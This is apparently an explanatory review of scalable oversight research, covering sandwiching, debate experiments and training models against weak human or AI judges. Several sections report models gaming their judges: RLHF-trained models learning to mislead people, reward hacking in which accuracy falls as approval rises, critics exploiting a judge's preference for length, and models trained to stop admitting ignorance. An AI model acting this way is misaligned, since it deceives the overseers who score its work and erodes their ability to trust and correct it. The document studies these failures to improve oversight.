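A layperson who judges a medical answer lacks knowledge that other people have written down. Teachers have worked out how to explain it, and a language model has learned from their explanations. If a layperson asks why clarithromycin is dangerous with warfarin, the model can adapt an explanation written for students. A superhuman system that used a concept new to humans would have to invent the explanation, and no human could tell whether it was accurate.

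A superhuman AI might be unable to explain its answers at all. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has to name the most likely next word in a document. It may choose correctly by combining many statistical patterns that it can't describe. If a different word is easier to defend, training the model to win debates could teach it to choose that word instead. They expect this problem wherever recognising complex patterns works better than explicit reasoning.

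The best reply is that overseers don't always need to understand an idea to test claims based on it. The legal meaning of "consideration" is as new to a layperson as a concept nobody has had, and laypeople can't look it up in experts' writing during the inner loop of a sandwiching experiment. Without that help, they can still check whether a model contradicts itself or ask a second model to find mistakes.

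Researchers can also measure how quickly a technique gets worse as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that did this for four games. Debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. Such a trend can warn of future problems, but extending it to superhuman systems assumes that an idea no human has is just a harder version of one the overseer happens not to know.

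Researchers could test part of that assumption by inventing a body of knowledge, training a model on it without any teaching material, and checking whether laypeople judge the model's answers as well as they judge answers about law or medicine.

Some debate experiments create a much simpler gap by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single advocate, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues call this a "limited notion of expertise gap". The judges already had every concept they needed and could have closed the gap by reading the story. They could also trust the debaters' quotations, which the software verified, whereas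 a layperson may read an accurate quotation from a legal judgment and still not know what follows from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, so some of that advantage probably comes from finding evidence rather than from judging arguments better.

### Training against a judge who makes mistakes

In most sandwiching experiments the model is fixed, but training it on a weak judge's verdicts can change which mistakes it makes.

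Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The model gets 45 + 20 = 65 approvals. If training rewards approval, the model can raise its score by answering more questions correctly or, if the other 50 are too hard for it, by making its wrong answers more convincing. Once the judge approves 80% of the wrong answers, the model gets 45 + 40 = 85 approvals, though its accuracy is still 50%. Wrong answers now make up 47% of the approved answers, up from 31%, but anyone who tracked only approvals would think the model had improved.

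Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer two-choice questions about stories and to write programs. Having people score every answer during training would have been too expensive, so they used automatic scores that imitated human approval. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

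Training made the models' work more convincing but hardly more correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. For programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones still passed the simple tests the judges wrote.

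In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems with the story task: the automatic judge never saw the stories during training, and the model saw extracts so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. When they re-ran one version of the task with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

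In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen's team replied that many developers shorten texts during training, and that hiding the story from the automatic judge imitated people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some force, since scalable oversight has to deal with judges who lack crucial information. But a superhuman model would have the information its judge lacked, whereas this model usually didn't have it either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about both ordinary training and superhuman systems.

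*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test, run at Google DeepMind, although the judge was an AI. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each solution was correct. The trained model could see the whole problem and soon solved such problems better than its judge could. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

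When the model trained against the judge alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and largely stayed there. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

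(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict how much a critic can explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them.

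In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern with much smaller models and school mathematics. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge. The judge's approval rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With the worst judge, approval rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

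A lenient judge can also teach a model to stop admitting ignorance. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models could answer a factual question or say "I don't know". An AI judge at its default setting approved 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question. Human overseers of such a model would lose its "I don't know", one of the few warnings that don't depend on their own knowledge.

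Experiments with a fixed model are still useful, mainly when a technique fails. Overseers who miss an ordinary model's errors will probably miss more once training makes those errors persuasive. A success is harder to interpret, because judges who catch an unskilled deceiver may not catch a skilled one. When Michael and colleagues assigned GPT-4 to defend a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it defended the right one. Human advocates who defended wrong answers fooled the judges 40% of the time.

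### What the overseer wants

Most of these experiments also give everyone the same goal of finding the correct option. People who ask an AI for real work have to communicate what they want. In a forum discussion of artificial sandwiching, in which a weak model replaces the human non-expert, one participant argued that the interesting problem is how to get information about a person's goals into a more capable AI, and that multiple-choice questions leave it out.

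Suppose a woman with cancer asks which of two treatments she should have. One would probably give her four more months of life, and the other has far fewer side effects. Oncologists can check both claims, but they can't say which treatment is right for her without knowing what she cares about. Scoring advice against an expert reference that marked one treatment as correct would therefore not measure whether the advice was good.

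When a question was ambiguous, judges in the debates about stories had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues point out that in ordinary use, the right reading would depend on the judge's situation, values and reasons for asking, which debaters would have to find out. Debaters might also persuade the judge to accept a reading that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

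Researchers can include goals in an experiment, as they did when they steered a model with a tree of simple questions. But in that design the goal is complete before the work begins, and people often discover what they want only when they see a draft.

Work with no single correct version can still have recognisable flaws. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Counting flaws works for false claims and important omissions, but it doesn't show whether a summary met its reader's needs.

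Irving and Askell sensibly suggested starting with questions that have known answers, but this leaves the harder questions untested. Kenton and colleagues say methods like debate are most needed for tasks such as summarizing long documents, doing open-ended research and making trade-offs between values, but they tested debate on mathematics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate on programming and logic puzzles, and treats its value in fuzzier domains as a hypothesis.

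### Trained specialists with time and tools

Experiments with lay overseers may also underestimate how well people will be able to oversee superhuman AI. A laboratory checking a superhuman system's research could choose the best specialists, train them and let them spend days on one result with whatever software they needed. It would not hire anonymous online workers and give them a few minutes per answer.

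Choosing and training overseers could help considerably. The two best judges in the story debates made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. In 33% of the debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. A rule requiring another round might prevent some of these mistakes.

Specialists may also be harder to fool than laypeople, even when the gap between judge and model is the same size. If only the gap mattered, an expert overseeing a superhuman model would do no better than a layperson overseeing an expert-level one. Wang found that better judges were fooled less badly, and that the size of the gap did not predict how soon a judge was fooled. But the study had too few combinations of judge and model to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap, and nearly all the judges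 were at least as large as the models they judged.

Specialists with time and tools still make many mistakes on hard enough questions. For one part of FindTheFlaws, clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions. They could search the web, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. In the study's single-clinician baseline, which covers the 222 questions with the most reliable answers, the clinician accepted 92% of GPT-4's correct answers but also 56% of its flawed ones.

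This test was unusually hard. Recchia and colleagues had deliberately chosen a set of questions, 80% of which GPT-4 got wrong, and many of the clinicians had trained in the UK while the exam was American. The clinicians may also have trusted GPT-4 too much, since nobody told them at first how badly it had done. After the researchers told them, the clinician who answered every question matched the answer key 57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%. The other clinicians' results hardly changed.

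There may also be too much output for specialists to check. At 29 minutes per answer, a clinician could review about 16 in an eight-hour day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it exceeds what experts can understand. In the open-source AI projects it examined, the amount of code had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. A specialist with two minutes per answer may have to rely on the same surface features as a layperson, in which case lay overseers are a less pessimistic stand-in than they seem.

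### The disappearing upper layer

Sandwiching needs experts who can outperform the model, and tasks where they can are becoming rarer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, the harder subset of the graduate-level science test. The specialists' 65% comes from the full set of questions, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But a score of 96% leaves only about eight errors in Diamond's 198 questions, so even perfect overseers could achieve an oversight gain of only 4 points.

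Some of those eight may be errors in the answer key. When specialists rechecked Diamond for FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues marked seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the original question writers. These may not be the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong. But the key has about as many doubtful answers as the model has errors, so when an overseer rejects one of the model's answers, researchers can't tell whether the overseer is right.

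This was already happening with early-2025 models, which found errors at least as well as human experts, or estimates of expert performance, on most parts of FindTheFlaws. The clear exception was Lojban, where experts did much better than every model. Far stronger models have come out since, so experts may have lost that lead too.

One response is to keep using older models that experts still outperform. This preserves the design, but an older model's errors may be easier to spot than a new one's. Another is to shift every role down a level so that a weak AI oversees a stronger one, as Kenton and colleagues did. Such experiments are fast enough to include training, but an AI judge may not share human weaknesses such as confirmation bias.

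### Scoring without experts

Researchers could also keep human overseers and the newest models, and replace the experts with some other way of scoring the verdicts.

Formal proof works for mathematics and some software. A computer program checks every step of a proof written in a special language. Overseers could judge an ordinary written version, and researchers could score their verdicts against the program's. However, the program checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written. It would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because no such primes exist. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question, and most questions in medicine or law have no formal version.

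Later outcomes can show whether a prediction was right. Overseers could decide which of a model's predictions about an experiment to believe, then wait for someone to run it. This is slow, and luck affects the results. If one method makes overseers right 70% of the time and another 80%, researchers would need about 290 judgments with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outcomes are less informative about advice. If a patient follows a model's recommendation and recovers, nobody knows whether a different treatment would have worked better.

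**Planted errors** come with an answer key because researchers know what they changed. FindTheFlaws combines planted errors with mistakes that models made on their own. Each of its five datasets pairs questions with long solutions or arguments, some correct and some flawed, and records what is wrong with the flawed ones.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the errors | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
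| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions from mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered expert-written solutions | The researchers |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three experts per sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and specialists revised most of them | 20 specialists, 17 with relevant PhDs |
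| Python650 | 648 programs, about half of them faulty | GPT-4 inserted a bug | Test cases and two programmers per program |

For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked the specialists to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the web and use a calculator. The first error also had to be clear enough that other specialists would agree on where the solution went wrong. The specialists changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts.

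Recording the error also lets researchers check why an overseer rejected an answer. On the medical questions, the single clinician judged 57.7% of all answers correctly, but identified the recorded error in only 34.4% of the flawed answers used for this comparison. The second figure is approximate because a language model decided whether the clinician's description matched the recorded one. An overseer who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason is right by luck, and a technique that produces many such rejections may fail on harder questions.

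Planted errors don't fully remove the need for experts. Researchers must start with a solution they know is correct and confirm that their change made it wrong. Test cases can check both for a program, but the science questions needed specialists. If no specialist could check the work, researchers would need another way to establish that the original solution was correct.

Overseers who catch planted errors may also miss the ones a model makes by itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their study may differ from those of a deceptive model. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had sabotaged, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own trained models, whose misleading answers nobody had planted.
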